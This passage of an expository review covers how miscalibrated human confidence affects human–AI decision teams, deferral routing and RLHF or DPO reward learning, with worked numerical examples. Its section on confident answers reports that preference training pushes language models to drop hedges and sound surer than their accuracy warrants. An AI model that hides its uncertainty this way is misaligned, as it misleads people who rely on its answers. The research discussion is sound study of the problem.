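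$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{pair}}=\frac{\text{log-odds}_{\text{person}}+\text{log-odds}_{\text{model}}}{1+\rho}$$

If the human and the machine each give A a 90% probability, the pair should be 99% sure when their correlation ρ is 0, 95% sure when ρ is 0.5, and no more than 90% sure when ρ is close to 1, because the second opinion then adds nothing. A system that assumes independence will report 99% whatever ρ is, so it will be overconfident when ρ is above 0, even though the human and the machine are both calibrated.

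In this symmetrical case, correlation makes the probability too extreme but doesn't change which class is most probable. Kerrigan and colleagues defend their method with a similar point, citing earlier work in which a rule that assumes independence still picks the best class when that assumption fails. They also found only weak dependence between people and models on their two datasets.

Other tasks may be less favourable. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models from OpenAI. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Byun and Wilder tried to lower these correlations by instructing the models to reason differently from people, but the correlation became negative in only one of twelve combinations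 of instruction and task.

The correlation of 0.963 may overstate how much the forecasters' reasoning overlaps. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who both stay near 50% will err in the same direction every time, even if they have nothing else in common. The independence assumption concerns the correlation that remains once the true outcome is fixed, which could be much lower.

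Byun and Wilder show theoretically that a person can use a model to improve on her own judgement without knowing how good the model is. She can construct a rule that is certain to do so if the model's errors aren't positively correlated with hers and its output has at least some minimum correlation with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if her own judgement is noisy enough or the model is good enough to compensate.

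### What a single answer leaves out

Nalisnick and colleagues studied calibration in teams of one person and one model. They assume that both are calibrated, at least on average within some grouping of the cases, and that the person gives a single answer without stating her confidence. They treat that answer as a random draw from her private probabilities, so a doctor who thinks disease is 60% likely answers "disease" 60% of the time. These assumptions are generous about people's calibration, which makes the negative results stronger.

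One way to combine a model's answer with a person's is to train a second model on the first model's probabilities and the person's label. Another is to use Kerrigan and colleagues' confusion matrix. Both methods preserve the model's calibration under suitable conditions, but neither generally preserves the person's.

The person's calibration can be lost when the judgements are combined. Suppose a model gives every patient a 75% chance of disease. The doctor has noticed a sign that splits the patients into two equal groups, with true probabilities of 60% and 90%, and she is calibrated on both. Among the patients for whom she answers "disease", 40% come from the first group and 60% from the second, so 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78% of them have the disease. The best possible combination of the model's probability and her answer therefore gives all these patients 78%. This is correct on average,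 but too high for the first group and too low for the second, even though the doctor could tell the groups apart.

In Nalisnick and colleagues' simulations, the best possible combination had an ECE of 0 within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the person and model saw overlapping information and 0.14 when they saw separate information. More data can't reduce this error, because a single label doesn't show how unsure the person was. The researchers suggest collecting several answers from the person, or training the model to be calibrated within the person's groups as well as its own. Stated confidence could supply the same information directly, but they left it out because people are usually bad at giving it. They leave combination methods that accept miscalibrated confidence to future work.

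The confusion-matrix method can also double-count evidence when the person and the model look at the same input. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 70%, which is exactly right given everything in the image. A person who sees only that image, and is right 80% of the time, answers A. The method multiplies the model's odds of 7/3 by 4 to get 90%, but her answer has added no information, so the probability is still 70%. Double-counting is more likely with better models because they leave less for the person to add.

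Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by adjusting an image classifier's confidence and combining each version with human labels from ImageNet-16H. The best-calibrated version never produced the best human-model combination. Kerrigan and colleagues had found that calibrating the model generally made the combination more accurate, but both results may hold. Calibration can improve on gross overconfidence, and a slightly different setting can do better still if it happens to offset the double-counting.

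Next they used HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with patient records, and trained classifiers to stand in for people. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated image model did produce the best pair. This held even after the researchers replaced some of the person's answers with wrong ones, or shifted up to 40% of them towards a favoured diagnosis. The predicted pattern appeared in 55 of the 56 combinations of simulated person, measure and corruption. So a biased person can still be a useful partner if she has separate information and the system has an accurate record of her biased answers.

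### Deferral

Instead of merging two answers, a system can choose who gives the only one. In deferral, a routing component looks at each case and hands it to the person if

$$P(\text{person is right}\mid \text{case})\;>\;\text{the model's highest class probability}$$

and otherwise lets the model decide. This rule gives the fewest errors if both sides of the comparison are correct. The right-hand side comes from the model. The left-hand side is harder, because the router must estimate how well the person will do on a case that she usually hasn't seen yet.

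The easiest estimate of a person's accuracy to get is their own. Suppose there are 300 cases in three groups of 100, and a calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers in the first group, 90% in the second and 97% in the third. One person claims to be right 95% of the time but is right 75% of the time. Another claims 70% but is right 95% of the time. The table shows the number of right answers if the router uses each person's claimed accuracy.

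| Model's confidence | Overconfident person | Underconfident person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 (deferred) | 80 (kept) |
| 90% | 75 (deferred) | 90 (kept) |
| 97% | 97 (kept) | 97 (kept) |
| **Total** | **247** | **267** |
| Total with correct routing | 267 | 287 |

Each error means 20 fewer right answers. The overconfident person makes the team worse than the model alone, which an audit of the deferred cases would reveal. With the underconfident person, the team performs only as well as the model alone, and her skill is harder to discover because the router never sends her a case.

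People who make the final decision often also decide whether to rely on the model or on themselves. Suppose the overconfident person, who always feels 95% sure but is right 75% of the time, reviews 200 cases on which the model is 90% confident. She overrides the model whenever she disagrees and feels surer. If her errors and the model's are independent, they disagree on 60 cases, and the model is right on 45 of those. She overrides all 60, so the team's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. Someone who never feels surer than the model would override nothing, so the review would take time without improving accuracy.

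A router can avoid relying on self-reported confidence by learning from past cases where both the person's answer and the truth are recorded. According to an analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues, deferral doesn't change each member's calibration, because whoever receives a case answers it alone. But the router's own estimates must be calibrated within groups fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is better. They recommend giving the router the model's output as well as the original data, which most current designs don't do.

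The more specialised the person's knowledge, the finer those groups must be. A router that could predict exactly when a dermatologist will recognise a rare lesion might contain most of what is needed to recognise the lesion without her.

Often the router can't achieve this, because the person has information it lacks. Suppose a doctor has read the patients' notes, while the model and the router have only the scans. Among patients with similar scans, the notes make the answer clear for half, and she is right in 95% of those cases. For the other half the notes don't help, and she is right in 55%. Her average is 75%, so the router sends every case to the model, which is right 80% of the time. Sending her only the first half would have raised overall accuracy to 87.5%. Better training of the router won't help, because the two halves can't be distinguished from the scans.

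A person's confidence might help a router decide which cases to give her, even if she is poorly calibrated. Suppose she reports 85% after reading helpful notes and 70% after reading unhelpful ones. Both numbers are wrong, but the router can still use them to pick the right cases for her. Her self-reports are therefore worth collecting for deferral, provided the router learns from her record how they relate to her accuracy. However, she must look at every case before reporting her confidence, which uses up much of the time that deferral was supposed to save.

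Xu and colleagues measured only a small gain from recalibrated routing. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, while the majority answer of lay people was correct on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to show that the 0.4-point gain over GPT-5-mini was real.

Perfect routing would have raised accuracy much more, to about 78%, because the people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The routing rules left 93% to 99% of the questions to the model. On the three datasets about detecting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibration can't fix this, because it adjusts the confidence levels without adding information about which answers are wrong.

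### When people's confidence moves towards the model's

A person's confidence can change when they work with a model, although the discussion so far has treated it as a fixed habit that a system could measure. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts about each, such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI model that displayed its answer and confidence, then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, the model was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%. The participants' own accuracy was about 64%.

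Li and colleagues divided participants into six groups. Half learned after each question whether they had been right. The groups also differed in who made the final decision: the person, with advice from the model; whichever of the two was more confident; or the model, while the person watched.

Alignment here is the gap between each participant's average confidence and the model's 80.4%. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people worked with the model, and after the model had gone it was still 0.30 smaller than at the start. Confidence fell among some participants who had been surer than the model and rose among some who had been less sure. Their accuracy didn't change. The model's role made no detectable difference, so watching the model seems to have been enough to bring people's confidence closer to its own.

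Feedback weakened the effect. Without it, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations during collaboration and remained 0.41 smaller afterwards. With feedback it shrank by 0.32, and the difference that remained afterwards was no longer statistically significant. (Feedback is also one of the methods researchers use to train people's confidence directly.)

No group worked through all three stages without a model, so practice could account for some of the change. Each stage also used different questions, and Li and colleagues didn't match them for difficulty. The weaker effect with feedback and the movement from both directions fit their explanation better than they fit a general rise in confidence, but a control group would have strengthened the case.

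In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the model, so any further rise towards the model's confidence made their calibration worse. Confidence also became less useful for identifying the more accurate participants. Before the collaboration, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 during collaboration and 0.03 afterwards, neither significantly different from zero.

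This undermines the combination rule, which requires the person's report to be independent of the model's output given the true class. The clearest violation occurs when people report their confidence after seeing the model's. In the advisory condition, participants' average confidence was 7.9 percentage points from the model's before they saw its answer and 3.0 points away in their final decisions. Suppose someone would give A 60% on their own, but reports 80% after seeing that the model gives it 90%. Multiplying the odds for 80% and 90% gives 97%, which counts the model's evidence twice. Using the original 60% instead would give 93%.

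Asking for a person's judgement before showing her the model's keeps the model's confidence from influencing hers on that question. However, participants in the experiment did report first, and their confidence still shifted because they had seen the model's confidence on earlier questions. Her reports therefore depend on which model she has been working with. If a developer replaces a model that displays 80% confidence with one that displays 95%, her "85%" may come to mean something different, and using her record from before the change will give it the wrong weight.

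Siding with the more confident party also becomes less useful. In the extreme case where people's confidence matched the model's and carried no other information, the choice between them would be random. If people were right 64% of the time and the model 80%, the team would be right 72% of the time, which is worse than always using the model. In the condition where the more confident party decided, participants with a higher ECE tended to be in less accurate teams (correlation −0.43). Part of this may reflect skill, since people who get more questions wrong at the same confidence have a higher ECE and also contribute more wrong answers.

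A model's display can change people's answers as well as their confidence. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Leaving out stated confidence therefore doesn't protect a system from the display's influence, because a confusion matrix from people working alone would not describe these assisted answers. The matrix has to come from people who answered under the same conditions, and even then its user can't assume that their mistakes are independent of the model's.

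## Preference judgements and learned rewards

Developers of language models often collect human judgements long before anyone uses the finished system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater's misplaced confidence can therefore affect answers to prompts she never saw.

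Preferences don't always have a right answer to score confidence against, so the examples below assume that one answer really is better, as when only one of two programs works.

### From choices to rewards

Reward models typically rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

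Here β is the rationality coefficient, the learner's assumption about how reliably the rater picks the output with the higher reward. With β at 0 she picks at random, and with a very large β she almost never picks the worse output. Solving for the reward gap gives

$$r_A-r_B=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability of preferring A. Suppose β is 1 and a rater states 95% confidence in A, but is right only 75% of the time at that level. The learner should infer a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. If it takes her figure at face value, it infers ln 19, or 2.94, which is about 2.7 times as large.

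A model trained on reward alone can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so during RLHF developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the new and original models multiplied by a strength, λ. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of producing A rather than B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\lambda}$. The table shows the result for a model that originally produced A and B equally often.

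| Confidence in A | Reward gap | Odds of A to B, λ = 1 | Odds of A to B, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 | 9 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19 | 361 |

Only the ratio of the gap to λ matters, so inflating every gap 2.7 times has the same effect as cutting the penalty to 37% of its intended strength. The same is true of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) gives a version of the DPO loss in which one coefficient controls how far the model may move from the original. Inflated preferences move the model as far as a smaller coefficient would. A developer who sets the penalty by trial and error might cancel a uniform exaggeration without noticing it.

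Changing the penalty can't correct uneven overconfidence among raters. Suppose one rater prefers A with 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time at that level, while another prefers B with 80% confidence and is calibrated. A reward model trained on both soft labels learns their average, which for A is (95% + 20%)/2 = 57.5%, so A gets the higher reward. If the first rater's confidence is corrected to 75%, the average for A falls to (75% + 20%)/2 = 47.5%, and B gets the higher reward. The uncorrected labels give the reward gap the wrong sign, which no positive value of β or λ can reverse.

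If the second rater had exaggerated her log-odds by the same factor as the first, she would have stated 97.6% for B, and the average would have favoured B at 51.3%. The harm here comes from the raters differing in how much they exaggerate, so a project would have to correct each rater's figures separately.

Uneven overconfidence can also distort the learned rewards when raters never judge the same pair. If the overconfident rater handled all the medical questions, the reward gaps on those questions would be 2.7 times as large as they should be. Training would then change the model's medical answers too much compared with its other answers.

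### Misjudging how reliable raters are

Many preference datasets record only which output the rater chose, so the learner has to use β to represent the rater's reliability. If all the evidence comes from equally reliable raters and the rewards can take any value, changing β only rescales the rewards. β matters more when the learner weighs a rater's choices against other evidence.

For example, suppose a learner has two possible reward functions. Under the first, A beats B by a point, and under the second, B beats A by a point. Earlier evidence puts the probability of the second at 85%. A rater now picks A. If she is right 75% of the time, her choice should raise the probability of the first function from 15% to 35%. If the learner instead treats her as right 95% of the time, that probability rises to 77%, and the first function becomes the more likely one.

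Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this kind of error with simulated people who gave feedback about routes through a grid of coloured squares. The learner inferred the reward for each colour from this feedback, with β set to 1, to its true value, or to a value fitted to 20 earlier pieces of feedback with known rewards. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted value did almost as well as the true one and much better than β = 1.

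Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If B is better by one point but the rater picks A by mistake, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 25% when β is 1.10, 5% when β is 2.94 and 0.7% when β is 5. With a high β, a single mistake can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function. A low β makes the learner slower to settle on a reward function, but if the rater never makes mistakes, the true one still fits the rater's choices as well as any other.

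Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, such as when the simulated people gave too little weight to later rewards, but it didn't help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. β is a single number that controls how much the learner discounts someone's choices, and it doesn't represent the direction in which those choices are biased.

β affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting, too. Demonstrations, in which the person performs the task, were the most informative feedback when people were highly reliable. Comparisons were better when people made many errors. Someone acting almost at random in a demonstration has many uninformative actions to choose from, whereas a well-chosen comparison leaves only two useful options.

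Ghosal and colleagues' study with real people had only seven participants. The participants' comparisons were close to optimal, so fitting β to them made little difference. Fitting β helped more with the participants' demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. The study therefore gives little direct evidence about raters who compare two long answers on an unfamiliar subject, who probably make more mistakes.

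### How much a wrong model of the rater can matter

β is one part of a learner's model of human behaviour, and any such model will be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, investigated how much that matters when a learner infers rewards from demonstrations. They measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour that the learner assumed.

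Their first result is that, for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model error, however small, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour stays within that limit but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She behaves exactly as the learner's model predicts unless her reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case she gives a billion times the usual weight to a tiny interval around one number. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. But if the learner's only observation falls inside it, that observation is decisive evidence that her reward parameter is below 0.001, and a learner whose model leaves out this exception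 will miss it.

Such a case is unlikely in practice because the quirk has to sit exactly where the observed actions fall. Hong and colleagues exclude it by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. If both the real person and the assumed model meet this condition, then

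$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{model error}$$

where θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̂ is the inferred one, and the model error is the average KL divergence over the situations the person encounters. Halving the model error therefore halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved their assumed model of the players from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour. They saw no sign that a small error in this model produced a large error in the inferred reward.

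These theorems concern demonstrations, and only part of them carries over to comparisons. The negative result relies on hiding a spike among continuous actions, which is impossible with only two options. The reasoning behind the bound applies to a single Bradley–Terry comparison with plenty of data if the reward gap stays within a fixed range. With β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0475 at p = 0.95.

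For the rater who states 95% instead of 75%, the KL divergence is 0.144. The bound on the squared error in the reward gap is therefore 2/0.0475 × 0.144, or about 6.1, and the actual squared error is 3.4. The bound holds but allows a large error. It also doesn't cover a neural reward model as a whole, because log-concavity generally fails for a network's parameters.

Near-certain preferences cause the most trouble. If a rater states 99.9% when 99% would be right, the KL divergence is only 0.007, about a twentieth of that in the previous example. Yet the reward gap inferred from her answer is too large by 2.3, compared with 1.8 there.

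Errors of this kind can spread to comparisons that nobody made. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which people prefer one output to a second 99% of the time, but prefer the second to a third only 2% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds add, so people should prefer the first to the third 67% of the time. Two trained models that are each off by about one percentage point on the first pair can predict 96% and 50% instead. Overextreme raters make more judgements near 0% or 100%, where small errors have this effect.

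### Do strength ratings track reliability?

Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, rather than assume that every choice is equally reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use stored memories, raters choose from "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same" and the two matching options for B. Developers then have to decide how "much better" should affect training. They could use it to require a larger reward gap, to give the comparison more weight in the loss, or to set a soft label such as 0.95.

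With a soft label of 0.75, training pushes the reward gap towards 1.10 and no further. A hard label with a low weight has less influence on training, but it still pushes the gap to grow without limit unless similar comparisons have the opposite label.

Neither method removes the effect of uneven overconfidence. Afzali and colleagues weight each comparison by twice the amount by which confidence exceeds 50%. For the two raters above, this rule would give the choice of A a weight of 0.9 and the choice of B 0.6, so A would get 60% of the total weight. If the first rater's confidence were corrected to 75%, her weight would fall to 0.5 and A's share to 45%.

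In their experiments, Afzali and colleagues took the confidence weights from a small language model trained on a portion of the human choices. They report that this worked better than training on all the human labels, based on another reward model's scores. They call the weights well calibrated because the values lie between 0 and 1, but a value in that range can still be far from the true chance of being right.

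*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of people's ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first rated "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 they had first rated "slightly better" (59%). With so few comparisons, chance could explain the difference. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" cases.

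Even if the difference is real, 74% self-agreement is low for answers rated "much better". If we ignore ties and assume that a rater picks her usual favourite independently each time with a fixed probability, she must pick it about 85% of the time to agree with herself 74% of the time. The corresponding figure for "slightly better" is about 71%. On this rough calculation, a soft label of 0.95 for "much better" would be too high.

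*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checks strength ratings in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset published by Nvidia, against other people's judgements by withholding one annotator's judgement at a time. When the remaining annotators all favoured the same answer, the more strongly they preferred it, the more likely the withheld annotator was to favour it too. The paper says this doesn't show that the points on the scale are equally spaced or that the ratings are calibrated.

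Such a check can easily become circular. In the same paper, scoring the combined label against the annotations that had produced it gave 100% agreement at every strength except ties.

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) compares human confidence scores with the gaps between a reward model's scores, using 500 comparisons at each of four confidence levels, and reports a correlation. The reward model was trained on preferences from another AI model. Such a correlation could show that confidence carries information about the comparison, but not what probability each confidence score represents.

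Strength ratings seem to have some discrimination, but nobody has established their calibration. One response is to use only their order. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns preference strength from rankings, so it doesn't need to assign a number to each level. Its ranking signal is the amount of agreement among annotators, which stands in for other signs of strength. It also tries those agreement scores as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss, and the results illustrate how hard soft labels can be to use well.

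A reward model can also learn how opinion splits without anyone rating how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict what share of judges would prefer each answer. They used 50,000 judgements in each of two setups, with either ten judgements on each of 5,000 prompts or one on each of 50,000. With single judgements, they rewarded the model according to the Brier score of its stated probability. Its predictions were closer to the actual split than those from their standard fine-tuning on ten judgements per prompt, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.097. The judges were copies of Google's Gemini playing different characters, so the experiment tests the training method but reveals little about human raters.

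### When there is no stable preference

All these methods assume that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations reflect no stable preference. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 20% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help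 disabling a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM items. They judged that 25 (57%) reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected a preference the person had constructed on the spot, for example by focusing on a different aspect of the answer each time. The 57% figure can't be generalized to all PRISM ratings, because the 44 cases include only ratings that had changed by at least 15 points. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers thought the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

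The Bradley–Terry model can represent a rater who chooses A 75% of the time and B the rest. If her choice depends on which considerations come to mind, a modest reward gap summarises her preference fairly, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. If she has no preference, the gap should be zero, and she is overconfident if she reports a preference of any strength. If she reacts to wording or to the order of the answers, the reward model may learn those features as though people valued them.

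In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, so combining ratings did not cancel out the inconsistency.

That finding doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were more accurate. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to differ by 15 points, so some of the link between consistency and high harm ratings may come from the limits of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Most of their data are ratings of single items, and the researchers expect choices between two clearly unequal answers to be more stable.

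### A taste for confident answers

A rater can report the strength of her preferences accurately and still teach a model to be overconfident, if she prefers answers that sound sure. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four datasets of human preferences used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters disliked hedging and favoured plain statements over emphatic claims of certainty.

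A model that leaves out its doubts can mislead people just as much as one that claims certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to difficult questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on nearly 90% of answers with plain openings, about the same share as for openings like "I'm certain it's", but on only about 10% of answers with hedged openings.

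Raters in the preference data may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse, not because they disliked hedging. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. If the preference data had a similar gap, a rater who judged only accuracy would also have rejected hedged answers more often than emphatic ones.

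The reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger pattern. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If those scores followed Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters preferred the plain version 99.7% of the time, far more often than the raters in the datasets did. However, Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model openings with no answer attached, unlike the texts it had learned from.

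Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in the model's behaviour. Suppose raters choose the unhedged version of an otherwise identical answer 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the KL penalty weight λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the unhedged version by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that hedged half of these answers before training would then hedge fewer than 2% of them, whether or not it had become more accurate.

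Zhou and colleagues found a change in this direction in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. The models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while the earlier versions used more hedges. These models date from 2023 or earlier. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that other training text probably also affects how models express doubt, so raters may not be the only cause.

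Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a more controlled test on five reward models, including some of the best available. They changed only whether an answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. The models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct. Differences in content can't explain this bias, but the test doesn't show whether it came from human raters or another part of training.

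Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Training with a reward model that always follows this order wouldn't make a language model express every doubt. If a direct answer scores one point more than a hedged one when it is right and one point less when it is wrong, a model that is right 60% of the time scores higher by never hedging.

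They reduced the bias without collecting new judgements. They compared the reward models' internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction that separated the two, and removed it. Afterwards, all five models scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and scored hedged answers higher on questions where they had ranked the wrong answer above the right one.

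## When miscalibrated confidence is harmless or helps

A rater who states 95% confidence when 75% would be right inflates the learned reward gap from 1.10 to 2.94. The larger gap matters if developers use the reward model for training, but not if they only use it to pick the better of two finished answers, because the same answer scores higher either way.

### Decisions that need only the order

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give an extreme example of useful but miscalibrated confidence in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Someone who gives every true statement a probability of 2% and every false one 1% is terribly calibrated, but her probabilities would always show which statement is true in a pair with one true and one false.

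Overprediction keeps patients in order of risk, so a clinic with time for ten patients can use an overpredicting doctor's figures to choose the ten at highest risk. But it can also turn a true 0.40 probability of disease into a stated 0.69, which makes disease look more likely than no disease when it is actually less likely. To preserve the more likely answer in a two-class problem, a distortion must leave each probability on the same side of one half.

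Even that isn't enough when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a missed infection carries a loss of 2 and a needless treatment a loss of 1. If the probability of infection is p, the expected loss is 1 − p from treating and 2p from not treating, so treating is better when p is above one third. An overextreme doctor, at a strength of 0.3 in the distortion formula, states less than one third for any true probability below about 0.41. Patients whose true probability is between one third and 0.41 therefore go untreated when they should be treated. If the clinic knew her curve, it could treat everyone she puts above 0.20, the figure she gives when the true probability is one third.

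Often nobody knows in advance which cut-off people will apply to a stored probability. Baron and colleagues assume that every cut-off between 0 and 1 is equally likely, in which case the judgements with the best Brier score also lead to the best decisions. The cost of a distortion is then easy to calculate. For a cut-off t, let a needless action cost t and a missed one cost 1 − t. If the true probability is p and the stated one is q, the decision is wrong only when t lies between them, and the mistake costs |p − t|. Averaged over all cut-offs, the loss is

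$$\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)} |p-t|\,dt=\frac{(q-p)^2}{2}$$

Stating 0.31 for a true 0.40 costs about 0.004 on this scale, and stating 0.69 costs about 0.041.

When cases from several people are pooled, ranking them by stated confidence can also give the wrong order, even if each person's confidence ranks their own cases correctly. Suppose two radiologists each label 200 scans, and a supervisor can recheck half of the 400. The first states 95% confidence on half of her scans and is right on 75% of them. On the other half, she states 85% and is right on 60%. The second is calibrated and states 80% on half of his scans and 65% on the other half. If the supervisor rechecks the 200 scans with the lowest stated confidence, they will all be the second radiologist's, and the recheck will find 55 mistakes. Rechecking each radiologist's less confident half would find 75.

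Training also pools cases, because a model averages over inputs it can't tell apart. In one group of patients, everyone has a 0.40 probability of disease. In another, half have 0.05 and half have 0.70, averaging 0.375. The overextreme doctor's figures average 0.31 for the first group and 0.42 for the second, so a model trained on them would wrongly rank the second group as higher risk, even though she ranked all the individual patients correctly.

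### Errors that cancel in a pooled forecast

Suppose an event has a 50% chance before any evidence is seen, and two people with independent evidence each give it a calibrated 70%. Their odds are 7/3 each. Multiplying these gives combined odds of 49/9, a probability of about 84%, but the average of their forecasts is 70%. If each had overstated 70% as 84%, the average would have been right.

The same overstatement is an error if both people saw the same evidence, because the second opinion adds no information and the correct probability is still 70%. It's also an error if the system multiplies the odds instead of averaging the probabilities.

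| Evidence | Right answer | Average, calibrated | Average, overstated | Odds multiplied, calibrated | Odds multiplied, overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 70% | 84% | 84% | 97% |
| Shared | 70% | 70% | 84% | 84% | 97% |

The amount of overstatement needed also depends on the number of people. For five independent people at 70%, the correct combined confidence is 98.6%, but averaging five reports of 84% still gives only 84%.

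Forecasts may not show whether people's evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one coin, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the best joint forecast is also 2/3, but if they saw separate flips, it is 4/5.

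*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example with two experts. One forecasts 1/3 for the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 after that. The other forecasts 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. If both are calibrated, the event must happen on two-thirds of the days in the first third of the period, never in the middle third, and on two-thirds of the days in the last. Making the experts' average forecast more extreme would help in the middle third, where it would move from 1/3 towards 0, but would do nothing in the other two, where the average is exactly 1/2.

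### Making pooled forecasts more extreme

Forecasting researchers usually correct a timid average after pooling, a step they call extremising. Baron and colleagues use the formula

$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

which multiplies the log-odds of the average by a. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

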